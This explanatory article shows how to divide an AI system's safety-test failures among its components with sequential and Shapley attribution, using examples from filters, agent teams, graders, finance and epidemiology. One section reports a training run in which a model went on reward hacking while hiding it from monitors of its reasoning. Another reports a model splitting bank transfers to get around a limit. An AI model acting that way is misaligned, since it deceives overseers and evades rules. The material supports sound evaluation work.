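# Sequential and Shapley attribution of an AI system's safety-test failures to its components

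## What it means to divide a failure total among components

Failure attribution is the practice of dividing a system's failures among its parts. For an AI system, the failures usually come from a safety test, in which a developer sends the system a fixed set of requests or tasks, many of which aim to provoke harmful behaviour, and counts how often the system does something it should not. That count, or the corresponding rate, is the failure total. It describes the whole system, so a developer who wants to lower it, or to know which safeguard kept it low, must also determine how much of it each part accounts for.

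Few people use an AI model on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker et al., 2026) defines a model as trained parameters plus an architecture, and a system as the model plus additional components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) uses a similar definition, gives content filters as an example of the other components, and adds that evaluation results may depend substantially on how the developer has configured the system. In attribution, a component is any part that the developer can change or switch separately, such as a model version, a filter, or a system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer places before the user's input). A configuration is one setting of all the components.

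OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), the safety document published alongside the product, provides an example of a failure total. OpenAI ran prompts meant to produce images that violate its policies. With one of the two new models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, the safeguards blocked another 21.9%, and an unsafe image reached the user in 1.09% of cases, which is the failure total. OpenAI limits the finding to that fixed set of prompts and to the model and safeguard configurations it tested, so a developer who changes a filter has to measure the total again.

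Ordinary testing does not show how to divide a failure total among components. *SETA* (Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) points out that an end-to-end test can show that a system failed but not which component was at fault, while testing each component in isolation misses faults that arise when components work together. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which sorts 150 production incidents into 23 failure modes, also concludes that multi-component systems fail in ways that their individual components do not. Attribution therefore starts by measuring the whole system in more than one configuration.

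### A thousand harmful requests

Suppose a chat system has two components that affect its safety. The model comes in two versions, with and without safety training, and a filter is either on or off. The developer sends 1,000 harmful requests through each of the four configurations and counts a failure whenever the system complies.

| Model | Filter | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| without safety training | off | 1,000 |
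| with safety training | off | 200 |
| without safety training | on | 100 |
| with safety training | on | 20 |

The two safeguards, the model and the filter, together prevent 980 failures. Dividing that total means deciding how many to attribute to each.

One way to divide the total is to add the safeguards one at a time and credit each with the failures it removes. If the model comes first, failures drop from 1,000 to 200, and the filter then reduces them to 20, so the model is credited with 800 and the filter with 180. If the filter comes first, it is credited with 900 and the model with 80. Both divisions correctly add up to 980, but the model's share is more than four times the filter's in the first, while the filter's share is more than eleven times the model's in the second.

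Each number in these accounts is a marginal contribution, the change in the failure total when one component changes and the others stay as they are. For teams of cooperating language-model agents, *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines the effect of an intervention on one agent with the status of all the other agents held fixed. A component's marginal contribution is therefore always relative to a particular setting of the others. The model's marginal contribution is 800 with the filter off and 80 with the filter on. The training is identical in both cases, and the contributions differ only because the filter leaves fewer requests for the training to stop.

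Assume that adding one safeguard never lets through a request that the other would have stopped. The requests then fall into four groups: 720 that either safeguard would stop alone, 80 that only the model stops, 180 that only the filter stops, and 20 that get past both. In both accounts, the 80 count toward the model and the 180 toward the filter. The accounts differ only over the 720, all of which go to whichever safeguard the developer counts first.

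The same 720 is the size of the interaction, which is the difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects. Separately the safeguards prevent 800 and 900 failures, which sum to 1,700, and jointly they prevent 980, so the interaction is minus 720. The safeguards don't interfere with each other here, since the filter stops 90% of all the requests and also 90% of the 200 that get past the model. The interaction appears because the developer is adding counts, whereas the fractions that successive safeguards let through multiply (a tenth of a fifth of 1,000 is 20). Someone who worked with ratios would report no interaction. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, face the same choice of scale with disease risks and also choose the additive one, which is the natural choice for dividing up a count.

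Real safeguards show the same pattern. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports on 685 rule-breaking images generated by an earlier image product. A check on the images would have caught 598 of them, a check on the prompts 529, and the two together 658, leaving 27 that neither caught. OpenAI also reports an "incremental" figure of 60 for the prompt check, which counts the images it catches that the image check misses. This figure credits the image check first. Reversing the order credits the prompt check with 529 images and the image check with 129. OpenAI labels the column and prints the standalone figures beside it, so a careful reader can reconstruct both orders. But a reader who saw only the 60 could conclude that the prompt check hardly matters, even though it would have caught 77% of the images by itself.

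OpenAI's two checks also differ from the invented example in that the images one check misses seem to be somewhat harder for the other as well. If their misses were independent, about 20 of the 685 images would get past both, but 27 did.

The model also affects the result, as OpenAI's figures for two modes of the product show. In standard mode, 22.0% of the generated images broke the rules, and the checks caught 96.1% of those. In "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it draws, 6.7% broke the rules, and the checks caught 87.5% of those. The final share of safe outputs was almost the same, at 99.1% in standard mode and 99.2% in thinking mode, so readers can't tell from these totals how differently the model and the checks contributed in each mode.

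### The 20 that remain

Besides crediting components for the failures they prevent, a developer who sees 20 failures in the full system wants to know where those failures come from, and this question is perhaps more urgent.

Measuring a component's effect means replacing it with something else, called its reference state. For the 980, the reference state was the absence of protection, either a model without safety training or no filter. For the 20 remaining failures, the natural reference state is instead an ideal version of the component. A perfect model would have refused all 20 requests, so the model's shortcomings account for 100% of these failures. A perfect filter would have blocked all 20, so the filter's shortcomings also account for 100%, and the shares add to 200%.

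The arithmetic is correct. Each of the 20 failures required both that the model comply and that the filter let the result through, so removing either condition would have prevented the failure. Phenylketonuria, a disease that mainly involves intellectual disability, is a textbook medical example of this structure. *Educational note* explains that it results from certain genes in combination with a diet high in phenylalanine, each of them necessary and neither sufficient. The facts therefore do not determine what percentage of the disease is due to the genes.

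Epidemiologists have a general model for such cases. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, describe causes as sets of component causes that suffice for an outcome only together. *The causal pie model*, which applies the idea to biology, uses the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source. Each of the five is fully responsible for the light, so the system contains "500% causality", and such sums have no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland also note that the strength of one component cause depends on how common the other component causes are. In the example of the thousand requests, the filter prevents 900 failures when the model complies with every request and 180 when the model complies with one in five.

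Sums above 100% also occur in data. Mason and Tu cite a study of a childhood brain tumour in which two risk factors accounted for 55.8% and 52.1% of cases, even after the researchers adjusted each factor for the other. Together, the two factors accounted for only 79.1% of cases.

*Avoidable Portion of Tobacco-Attributable Acute Care Hospital Days and Its Cost* treats shares above 100% as an opportunity, since they mean that there is more than one way to prevent the same cases. Likewise, the developer can prevent all 20 failures by repairing either the model or the filter. Repairing both would still prevent only 20 failures, not 40. If the shares must sum to 100%, sequential attribution depends entirely on the order, because the component perfected first gets all 20 failures and the other gets none. Assigning ten to each seems reasonable but is only a convention, since no particular ten of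 the 20 requests belong to the model.

### Where the problem came up before

Other fields faced this problem long before AI developers did. European rules require insurers that use their own risk models to split each year's profit or loss among factors such as interest rates and exchange rates. *Profit and loss attribution* (Flaig and Junike, 2023) shows that the split can depend heavily on the order in which an analyst updates the factors. Banks face the same problem when they explain why two forecasts differ after several inputs have changed. According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), the inputs' shares add up to the whole gap in every order, but the order determines which input is assigned the effect of their interaction. Epidemiologists face it too when they divide the burden of a disease among its risk factors.

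Economists call this problem cost sharing, in which several parties split the bill for something they use together. *A Theory of Attribution* (Feldman, 2007) applies one theory of joint effects, based on the orders in which factors can arrive, to company costs, the causes of global warming and the assets in a portfolio. The best-known rule in this tradition is the Shapley value, which averages a component's marginal contribution over all orders. It comes from cooperative game theory, in whose terms the components are players and any set of switched-on components is a coalition.

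### Fair division and causal diagnosis

These fields divide totals for different purposes. In fair division, for example, three departments that share a building need shares that add up to the rent and a rule that none of them can call arbitrary. Two defensible rules can give different shares, and no experiment on the building would show which is correct. A causal diagnosis predicts how much the outcome will change if somebody changes a particular part, and that prediction can turn out to be false.

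Shares that describe the effect of an intervention are easily confused with shares that summarize what is known, because both are percentages. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, note that a common definition of the share of disease attributable to a risk factor only compares the risks of groups with different exposure. Under that definition, some share of cot deaths could be attributed to eating Swiss cheese. They give the share a causal meaning by redefining it as the fall in disease in a hypothetical population from which the risk factor was always absent. Others use the shares with no intervention in mind. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes how figures of about 25% for the major risk factors of breast cancer have led to the statement that 75% of the disease is not understood. Used this way, the shares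 summarize knowledge of the disease but can't guide treatment.

Legal responsibility mixes the question of which components elicited a failure with the question of which could have prevented it. Sun and colleagues recount the Chinese case of AlienChat, an application whose developers a court convicted of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developer, and not with the underlying model, because it found that the system's other components had elicited the behaviour. That finding does not rule out that a more cautious model would have refused anyway. A court can stop once it has identified a responsible party, but an engineer would want to answer both questions.

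For a failure total, the difference appears when the developer uses a division to make a prediction. Counting the model first attributes 800 to the model and 180 to the filter. If the developer switches the filter off in the full system, failures rise from 20 to 200, an increase of 180, which matches the filter's share. If the developer instead goes back to the model without safety training, failures rise from 20 to 100, an increase of only 80 compared with the model's share of 800. Counting the filter first gives the right figure for the model but one five times too high for the filter. Each order correctly predicts the effect of removing the component it counts last. Averaging the two orders treats the components more evenly, but in this example the average matches neither removal.

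An attribution is faithful if it correctly predicts how changing a component affects the failure total, and developers improve components more often than they remove them. Suppose the developer could halve the share of requests that get past the model, from 20% to 10%, or halve the share that gets past the filter, from 10% to 5%. As long as the two components' misses stay independent, either repair cuts the 20 failures to 10, even though one account gives the model more than four times the filter's share and the other gives the filter eleven times the model's. If the misses cluster, as they appear to in OpenAI's image checks, the two repairs may well reduce failures by different amounts, and the developer would have to measure which is better.

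So a division can be exact and fair by any reasonable standard and still lead the developer to repair the wrong component. Every method of dividing a failure total should be judged by whether a developer can tell from the shares what to repair and how much the total will fall afterwards.

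## Defining the total, the components and what replaces each one

In the example of the thousand requests, the developer already knew what counted as a failure, which parts to separate and what to replace each part with. With a real system, the developer has to make these choices before doing any arithmetic, and they can change the answer as much as the order can. Lu and colleagues bring them together in a framework for teams of language-model agents, though its mathematics isn't specific to agents. An attribution in this framework has three settings: a metric that assigns a number to each run of the system, a reference state for each component, and a weighting over the configurations in which the developer measures the component's effect.

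Let $v(S)$ be the failure total when every component in the set $S$ is in its reference state and all the others are as they normally are. The attribution to component $i$ is then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S} w_i(S)\,\bigl[\,v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\,\bigr]$$

where the sum runs over all sets $S$ that leave out $i$. In words: put some of the other components into their reference states and measure the total. Put component $i$ into its reference state as well and measure again. The difference is the component's marginal contribution in that setting. Do this for every possible selection of the other components, multiply each difference by its weight $w_i(S)$, and add up the results.

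$S$ contains the components that the developer has changed, whereas a coalition in game theory usually contains the components that are switched on. So if the total counts failures, a positive $\phi_i$ means that replacing component $i$ with its reference state increases failures. $v(S)$ is an expected value over the test tasks and the randomness in the system's behaviour, so any single test run only estimates it.

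In the thousand requests, the filter's marginal contribution was 180 with the trained model in place and 900 with the untrained one. From these same measurements, the filter's attribution is 180 or 900 if the developer gives one figure all the weight, and 540 if the developer weights them equally.

Leave-one-out attribution measures a component's effect only in the system as it stands, while the Shapley value takes a weighted average of its effect over every configuration of the other components. Lu and colleagues find that the two methods often rank agents similarly. A developer who plans to change only one component has good reason to prefer leave-one-out, because it measures the change they are about to make. The Shapley value makes more sense when the other components may change too.

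### What counts as one component

In the teams that Lu and colleagues test, each agent combines a language model, a prompt that gives it a role, and access to certain tools. Removing an agent removes all three. Replacing its model keeps the prompt and tools, and rewriting its prompt keeps the model and tools. So the reference state the developer chooses determines whether the component under study is the whole agent, its model or its prompt.

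How the developer divides the system into components also matters. One of the teams handles office tasks and has two agents with identical roles, the only agents that can use the email tools and the customer database. The second agent adds no gain when the first is present, so removing either one changes little, but removing both would leave the team unable to send email. If the developer lists the agents separately and tests the full team without each one in turn, both look dispensable, but the same test would presumably show the pair to be essential if they were listed as one component. Safety filters that check for the same thing raise the same difficulty.

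### What each reference state can tell a developer

Removal shows what the system would lose without the component. It suits safeguards that a developer could switch off, such as a filter, and it also shows what happens if one breaks down. It works poorly for components that the rest of the system needs in order to run. Many agent teams, for example, have an orchestrator, which assigns subtasks to the other agents and puts together the final answer. Without it, the team may produce nothing. Some researchers give such configurations a score of zero, but Lu and colleagues object that this can confuse an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

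The problem is worse for a failure total than for task success, because a system that doesn't run gets the lowest score for success but a perfect score for safety. Removing the language model from a chat system, for example, stops the harmful answers, so the model appears to be the source of every failure, which is true in a sense but not useful. To avoid mistaking a broken system for a safe one, the developer can exclude configurations that don't work or measure usefulness alongside failures.

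Replacing one model with another addresses a more common question, which is whether an upgrade helped or whether a different model would do better in the same role. For an upgrade, the natural reference state is the previous version. The result holds only for the particular substitute, and whether that substitute will help or hurt isn't obvious in advance. Lu and colleagues ran their agents on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from the same company, as the replacement. On the office tasks, replacing the model in the one to three highest-ranked agents raised the success rate by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points, though the agents together used 19% to 73% more tokens (the units of text models process).

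Using an improved prompt as the reference state measures how much better the component could do with changes that are already available. The result can be very different from that of removing the component. For example, in a team of agents that solves programming problems, only the Coder can write to the solution. Removing it lowered the success rate by 62 to 64 percentage points, averaged over configurations, in the teams without an orchestrator. Giving it an optimized prompt raised the rate by only 2 or 3 points. So although the team depends completely on its Coder, a developer looking for improvements should probably start with another component.

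Lu and colleagues also tested whether the mismatch leads to worse decisions. An existing method ranks agents by their Shapley values under removal and improves the prompts of the top-ranked ones. When the researchers improved one agent chosen this way, the mean success rate across their benchmarks and team structures was 44.2%. When they chose the agent by its Shapley value under the prompt change itself, the rate was 49.1%. This supports matching the reference state to the planned repair. But the researchers had to optimize every agent's prompt before measuring each new prompt's effect, so the better ranking is more useful for deciding which new prompts to keep than which to write.

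An ideal version of a component, the reference state for the 20 remaining failures in the example, shows the most that any repair of that component could achieve. No developer can install a perfect filter, but reviewers with enough time and expertise can sometimes stand in for one on a sample of outputs. If the total barely falls even then, improving the filter would achieve little. If it falls a lot, there is room for improvement, but the developer still doesn't know how much of it a real repair would achieve or what the repair would cost.

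### Removal and replacement in the same team

The clearest comparison of reference states comes from PlanCraft, a set of Minecraft-based planning tasks in which agents must craft a given item from the contents of an inventory. Lu and colleagues used five workers. All of them can look up recipes, but one can do nothing else, another can also move items, and a third can also use the furnace. A Crafter and a Validator can do all of this, and only the Validator may declare a task impossible. In the centralized version, an orchestrator directs the workers, who communicate only with it. In the hybrid version, they also communicate with each other. Two more versions have no orchestrator. The workers share their findings as equals in the decentralized version and work alone in the independent one.

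The researchers ran 100 tasks, three times each, with every combination of agents in their reference states, and computed each agent's Shapley value. They measured task success, so the results concern capability. The framework would also work with a failure rate, but the numbers don't carry over to safety tests.

To compare how widely the credit spread, they used normalized entropy, a measure borrowed from information theory. Take the size of each agent's attribution, ignoring whether it is positive or negative, and divide by the sum of all the sizes to get a share $p_i$. For $n$ agents the normalized entropy is

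$$H=-\frac{1}{\log n}\sum_{i} p_i\log p_i$$

It is 0 when one agent has the entire attribution and 1 when all the agents have equal shares.

| Team structure | Removal | Model replacement | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralized | 0.580 | 0.929 | 0.811 |
| Hybrid | 0.599 | 0.817 | 0.728 |
| Decentralized | 0.713 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Independent | 0.724 | 0.711 | 0.796 |

An entropy can be converted into the number of equally important agents that would give the same value. For the six agents in the centralized and hybrid teams, entropies of 0.580 and 0.599 both correspond to just under three equally important agents, 0.929 to about five, and 0.817 to about four.

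Most of the difference seems to come from the orchestrator. In every centralized and hybrid team, on all four benchmarks, including PlanCraft, removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points, more than removing any other agent did. Replacing the orchestrator's model changed the rate by between −4 and +3 points. The teams need an orchestrator, but which of the two models it uses hardly matters. A developer who saw only the removal figures might spend a lot on a better orchestrator model and gain almost nothing.

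Replacement also spread the credit more widely than removal in the centralized and hybrid teams on the other benchmarks, but not in the decentralized PlanCraft team, where the entropy was 0.713 under removal and 0.469 under replacement. The result also depends on the weighting. With leave-one-out weights, removal spread the credit more widely in the centralized PlanCraft team, with an entropy of 0.534 compared with 0.387 under replacement, while replacement still spread it more widely in the hybrid team.

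Entropy measures how evenly the effects are spread but ignores their size and sign. Across all the teams, the median effect of a replacement was 1.2 percentage points, less than half the 2.6 points for removal, and 46% of replacements helped. Measurement noise would also produce small effects on both sides of zero. The entropy of 0.929 is therefore better evidence that no single model swap matters much than that all six agents matter about equally.

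### The metric decides who looks responsible

The same researchers audited MDTeamGPT, a system in which agents play the members of a medical team. One agent sends the case to specialists, the specialists discuss it over several rounds, a lead physician summarizes the discussion, and reviewers check the reasoning and the safety of the advice. All the agents originally used GPT-5-mini. Lu and colleagues replaced it with Qwen 3.5 in one agent at a time and measured accuracy on 100 medical exam questions and the score on 200 medical ethics questions.

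The two metrics produced nearly opposite rankings of the agents. Replacing the Specialist's model lowered diagnostic accuracy slightly but raised the ethics score by 0.06, more than any other replacement. Replacing the Safety Reviewer's model, however, lowered both scores, accuracy by 0.010 and ethics by 0.08. Lu and colleagues then replaced the models of the Specialist, the triage agent and the reasoning reviewer together, which raised the ethics score by 4 percentage points and kept accuracy steady. Removing three agents instead lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points, so here too the reference state determined whether the change helped or hurt.

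The audit is small: an accuracy change of 0.010 on 100 questions is one question, and a ranking based on differences of that size could easily change with another hundred questions. The joint replacement result is more convincing than the rankings that led to it, because it is a direct measurement of a change a developer could make. Still, the audit suggests that the phrase "the agent responsible for the system's problems" is meaningless until the developer specifies which problems.

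Even within a single safety test, the developer has to decide at what point an action becomes a failure. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave language models a tool for making transfers in a simulated bank. The rules forbade transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger sum to get around the limit. The researchers counted attempted violations in a setting where the software blocked prohibited transfers, and completed violations in a second setting where it let them through. On prompts that required some arithmetic before the transfer, Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases in the first setting and completed one in 41% of cases in the second.

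Yu and colleagues interpret the gap as the share of unsafe intentions that enforcement suppressed, but the 41% comes from the setting in which the software blocked nothing, so it can't be measuring that. If they had counted completed violations in the other setting, where they assume perfect detection, the figure would have been zero. The gap must have some other source, such as attempts that failed for unrelated reasons or a model that behaved differently in the two settings. Their example points to a difference in behavior. Asked to transfer $2,000, the model split the sum in two when the software allowed violations and tried to send the whole amount when it didn't.

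The credit assigned to the blocking software depends on whether the total counts attempted or completed violations. The software gets credit for every transfer it stops if the total counts completions, but its marginal contribution to a total of attempts is zero in every configuration, except where the model behaves differently when it meets a block. A bank needs the number of completions to decide whether its customers' money is safe, while a developer needs the number of attempts to decide whether the model would be safe with a different tool or with a blocker that sometimes fails.

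It is best to record both attempted and completed violations. Completed violations are attempted violations minus the stopped ones, and the attribution formula only adds and subtracts totals. A component's share of the completed violations is therefore its share of the attempts minus its share of the stopped ones, provided that the developer uses the same weights and reference states throughout and takes all the counts from the same runs. Yu and colleagues' two rates come from separate settings, so they cannot be subtracted in this way.

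Their study also shows how a metric can make a result true by definition. They conclude that access to tools causes violations by comparing models with and without the transfer tool, but a model without the tool can't transfer money, so its rate of prohibited transfers must be zero. The informative comparison is with what the model wrote when it had no tool. Llama 3.1 never gave advice that broke the rules without the tool, but with it, the model tried to break the same rules in response to the same prompts. A failure total is only useful for attribution if a failure is possible in every configuration the developer compares.

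### Failures that leave the count

A total can also fall because the failures have become harder to see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacks was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before it answers. Reward hacks are solutions that earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. The run was small and was not part of any production model. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

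The report gives three percentages, each with a different base. During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent and solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common, both in relative terms. The share of reward hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This last figure is a share of hacks, so it doesn't mean that the model cheated silently on a third of its tasks.

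This rough calculation starts with 100 reward hacks, of which the model mentions 89 and carries out 11 silently. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features that go with them, there would be 126 at the end, about 80 mentioned and 46 silent. Despite this increase, a developer who counted only the hacks that the model admitted to would have recorded a fall of about 10%, and one who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have recorded a fall of 61%.

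Google also examined a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. Hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant in that run, which is fairly good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop. If a developer treated the penalty as a component and measured the total by reading what the model wrote, every rule for dividing the total would credit the penalty with a large reduction in failures. Switching the penalty off would seem to confirm this, because the recorded failures would go back up. The attribution would predict the recorded total correctly but be wrong about what the developer cares about.

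### The grader is a component too

A grader, often another language model, has to decide whether each output is a failure. In the medical audit, for instance, a language model compared the answers to the 100 open-ended ethics questions with reference answers and marked them right or wrong. The ethics score and any attribution based on it therefore depend partly on the grader.

To see the effect of a grader's errors, suppose that on the thousand requests the grader misses 5% of the real failures and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless outputs.

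| Model | Filter | Real failures | Failures the grader reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| without safety training | off | 1,000 | 950 |
| with safety training | off | 200 | 206 |
| without safety training | on | 100 | 113 |
| with safety training | on | 20 | 39 |

The grader's errors have little effect on the credit for prevented failures. Safety training appears to prevent 744 failures instead of the true 800 with the filter off, and 74 instead of 80 with the filter on. As long as the grader's error rates are the same in every configuration, they reduce every marginal contribution, including the filter's, by the same 7%, so the components' relative credit doesn't change.

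The full system's failure total has almost doubled, from 20 to 39, and about half of the 39 are false alarms. Halving either the share of requests that get past the model or the share that get past the filter lowers the reported total by only 9. A perfect grader would lower it by 19 without making the system any safer. This problem grows as a system improves, because real failures become rarer while the harmless outputs that a grader can misjudge do not.

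The grader's error rates may also differ between configurations, in which case its mistakes are counted in the shares of other components. Suppose the filter replaces whatever it blocks with a standard notice, which the grader always correctly marks as harmless. False alarms can then occur only on refusals that the model writes itself. With the trained model in place, switching on the filter lowers the reported total from 206 to 21, a contribution of 185. About 14 of those 185 were refusals that the grader had wrongly marked as failures and that the filter now replaces with the notice.

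Developers can handle this by listing the grader with the other components and giving it its own reference state, such as careful human review of a sample. Human reviewers also make mistakes, so this only approximates an ideal grader. But the grader is usually the easiest component to test, because the developer can regrade stored outputs without running the system again. If a company changes both its grader and its model between two releases, the difference between the two published totals reflects both changes. Grading the old outputs with the new grader separates them.

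## Attribution in a fixed order

A developer who regrades the old model's outputs with the new grader, and only then switches to the new model, is already using sequential attribution. The grader gets the first change in the failure total and the model gets the second. Running the old grader on the new model's outputs would have credited the model first. With more components the procedure is the same:

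1. Put every component in its reference state and measure the failure total.
2. Change one component to its version in the finished system, measure again, and credit that component with the difference.
3. Keep the change and repeat with the next component until all of them have changed.

Insurers call this method a waterfall. In *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations*, Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2025) trace it to the economists Oaxaca and Blinder, who used it in 1973 to break down wage gaps between groups of workers. Junike et al. also report that most practitioners still apply it once a year, in one arbitrary order.

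### Why the credits always add up

Write $V_0$ for the total in the starting configuration and $V_k$ for the total after $k$ changes. With $d$ components, the credits sum to

$$(V_1-V_0)+(V_2-V_1)+\dots+(V_d-V_{d-1})=V_d-V_0.$$

Every intermediate total appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and only the first and last totals remain (a telescoping sum). This holds for any system, and it holds even when a measurement is wrong, because an error in $V_1$ raises one credit and lowers the next by the same amount. So the credits adding up is not evidence that they are divided correctly.

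The $d$ components can be changed in $d!$ possible orders, which is 6 for three components, 5,040 for seven and more than 3.6 million for ten. One component's credit can take fewer values, at most $2^{d-1}$, or 64 with seven components, because it depends only on which components changed before it and not on the order they changed in.

One-at-a-time attribution avoids the choice of order. The developer changes one component, measures the system, and puts the component back before changing the next, so practitioners also call this "bump and reset". It takes $d+1$ measurements, as the sequential procedure does, or $d+2$ if the developer also measures the finished system to get the total change. The intermediate measurements don't cancel as they do in the sequential procedure, so the effects usually don't add up to the total change. Biewen (2012), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction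 Effects*, shows that the remainder is the sum of all interactions among two or more components.

He also proves that the order is irrelevant only if all those interactions are zero. Suppose the order makes no difference. Each component comes first in some order, where its credit is its one-at-a-time effect, so it must get that same credit in every order. The joint effect of any two components is then the sum of their separate effects, so no pair interacts. The same reasoning extends to groups of three or more components.

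Biewen applies this to the rise in German income inequality between 1999/2000 and 2005/2006. When each factor is changed alone, changes in the pay households earned for given characteristics explain about 35% of the rise, tax reform 25% and everything else 49%, for a total of 109%. Most of the excess over 100% comes from the interaction between pay and taxes. The pay changes moved more people into the bottom of the distribution, where few pay income tax, so the tax cuts affected fewer people. Across the six possible orders, the share attributed to tax reform ranges from 13% to 28% and the share attributed to pay from 22% to 35%.

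Biewen's remedy is to report interactions separately instead of dividing them among the components. In his view, it makes no sense to ask what percentage each of two people contributed to something neither could have done alone. The objection is fair, and the advice is easy to follow with two or three components. But seven components can have 120 separate interactions, and few readers of a safety report would know how to use them.

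### Twenty years of one bond

How much the order matters in practice depends on how strongly the parts interact. Flaig and Junike measured it for a corporate bond in US dollars, held by a European investor from 2003 to 2022 and always with ten years left to run. Its price in euros is

$$P=\frac{x}{(1+r+s)^{10}}$$

where $x$ is the value of a dollar in euros, $r$ the interest rate and $s$ the credit spread, the extra yield that investors demand because the borrower might default. Since the exchange rate multiplies the rest, the effect of a move in the dollar depends on where the other two stand.

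All of their results are percentages of the bond's nominal value. One-at-a-time attribution left an average of 0.4% unexplained per year, ignoring signs, but in 2020 the remainder was −2.4% when they updated the factors quarterly. Credit varied by a similar amount across the six orders. In 2022, again with quarterly updates, the exchange rate's credit differed by up to 1.9 percentage points between orders.

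Shorter intervals helped only a little. An analyst using monthly intervals, for example, runs the whole procedure within each month and adds up each factor's monthly credits. The average remainder was 0.4% with annual or quarterly intervals and 0.3% with monthly or daily ones. With monthly intervals, each factor's credit still differed across the six orders, by an average of 0.4 points for the exchange rate, 0.3 for the interest rate and 0.2 for the credit spread. Even with daily intervals, the interest rate's credit for 2003 varied by 0.9 points.

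The analyst also has to choose the length of the interval. Averaging over the six orders removes the dependence on order, but the averaged credit for the exchange rate in 2022 still varied by 1.0 point across the annual, quarterly, monthly, weekly and daily steps that Flaig and Junike used. The difference between monthly and daily steps stayed below 0.2 points in all twenty years, so monthly steps are probably fine for this bond.

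This example is a single bond with a smooth pricing formula and fairly mild interactions. Order can matter much more when safeguards overlap. In the example of the thousand requests, the order determined which safeguard got credit for 720 of the 980 prevented failures.

### A currency loss that disappears

Flaig and Junike's second example shows that a bad order can hide a factor completely. A European investor holds one unit of the S&P 500, a US share index, at 880 dollars when a dollar is worth 0.95 euros. To guard against a fall in the dollar, the investor also agrees to sell 880 dollars at that rate at the end of the year. With the dollar at $X$ euros and the index at $Y$ dollars, the holding is worth

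$$P=XY+880\,(0.95-X).$$

During 2003 the index rose to 1,110 and the dollar fell to 0.79 euros. The holding went from 836.0 to 1,017.7 euros, a gain of 181.7.

| Credit in euros | Exchange rate changed first | Share index changed first |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate | 0 | −36.8 |
| Share index | 181.7 | 218.5 |
| Total | 181.7 | 181.7 |

If the exchange rate changes first, the shares are still worth 880 dollars and the hedge covers all of it, so the fall in the dollar costs nothing. If the index changes first, the shares are worth 1,110 dollars when the dollar falls, and the hedge covers only 880. The investor loses 0.16 euros on each of the other 230 dollars, or 36.8 euros in total. A portfolio manager who saw only the first column would conclude that the hedge was complete. One-at-a-time attribution also assigns zero to the exchange rate and leaves the loss of 36.8 euros in the remainder.

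Flaig and Junike report that averaging the two orders attributes 20.45 of the 181.7 euros to the exchange rate and 161.25 to the index, but their own formula and prices give −18.4 and 200.1. Replacing the 218.5 in the table with the hedge's gain of 140.8 euros reproduces the printed figures, so this looks like an arithmetic slip. The sign matters because a falling dollar can't have helped this investor. Their conclusion still holds, since the average gives the exchange rate a nonzero amount even though one of the two orders gives it zero.

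An AI system can behave in the same way. Suppose an update lets a model browse the web and also adds a check for malicious instructions on web pages. If a developer adds the check first, it will prevent no failures, because the old model never reads web pages. Someone who relied on that result alone might drop the one component that makes browsing safe.

### From months to model releases

For an AI system, the natural intervals are releases. The developer attributes the change in the failure total between each release and the next, then adds up each component's credits across all releases. If every release changes a single component, the developer doesn't have to choose an order and needs only the failure totals of the released systems, provided that the tests and the grader stayed the same. If a release changes several components, the developer has to choose an order within that release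 and build configurations that never shipped, such as the new model with the old filter.

Assigning credit in the order changes were made makes the result depend on every change, including those later undone. Suppose a company starts with the untrained model from the thousand-request example, switches a filter on, trains the model, and then switches the filter off. Failures fall from 1,000 to 100, then to 20, and rise back to 200. The filter gets credit for preventing 900 failures but loses 180 of it when switched off, leaving 720, and the model gets 80. The filter keeps this credit even though it is off at both the start and the end. Comparing only those two endpoints would credit the model with all 800. The historical credits fairly describe what each release did at the time, but comparing the endpoints better shows what protects users now.

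Financial data allow ever finer time steps, and Junike and colleagues work out what happens to the credits as the steps shrink. If the value depends smoothly on the factors (the function is twice continuously differentiable), the credits in any given order converge to a limit. The limit is the same for every order if the factors' small movements are unrelated to each other. Exchange rates and interest rates often react to the same news, which probably explains why the credits in the bond data still differed between orders with daily steps. If the factors move together but never jump at the same moment, averaging the credits from any one order and its reverse gives the same limit as averaging over all orders.

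Without smoothness, there may be no limit. Junike and colleagues give an example with two factors that are always equal. The factors jump together, by 1, then 1/2, then 1/3 and so on, up or down at random. The value is the distance between them, so it is always zero. But an analyst who updates one factor before the other opens a gap at every jump and then closes it. The factor updated first is credited with 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without bound as the steps get finer, and the other with the negative of that sum, so the credits still add up to zero.

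Most changes to an AI system are discrete, because a filter is either on or off and a release replaces one model with another. Releasing components separately lets the developer test the system between changes. When two or more components arrive in one release, there is no intermediate version to measure, however often the developer runs the tests. An order and its reverse cover every possibility for two such components, but may not for three or more.

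### Removing one risk factor after another

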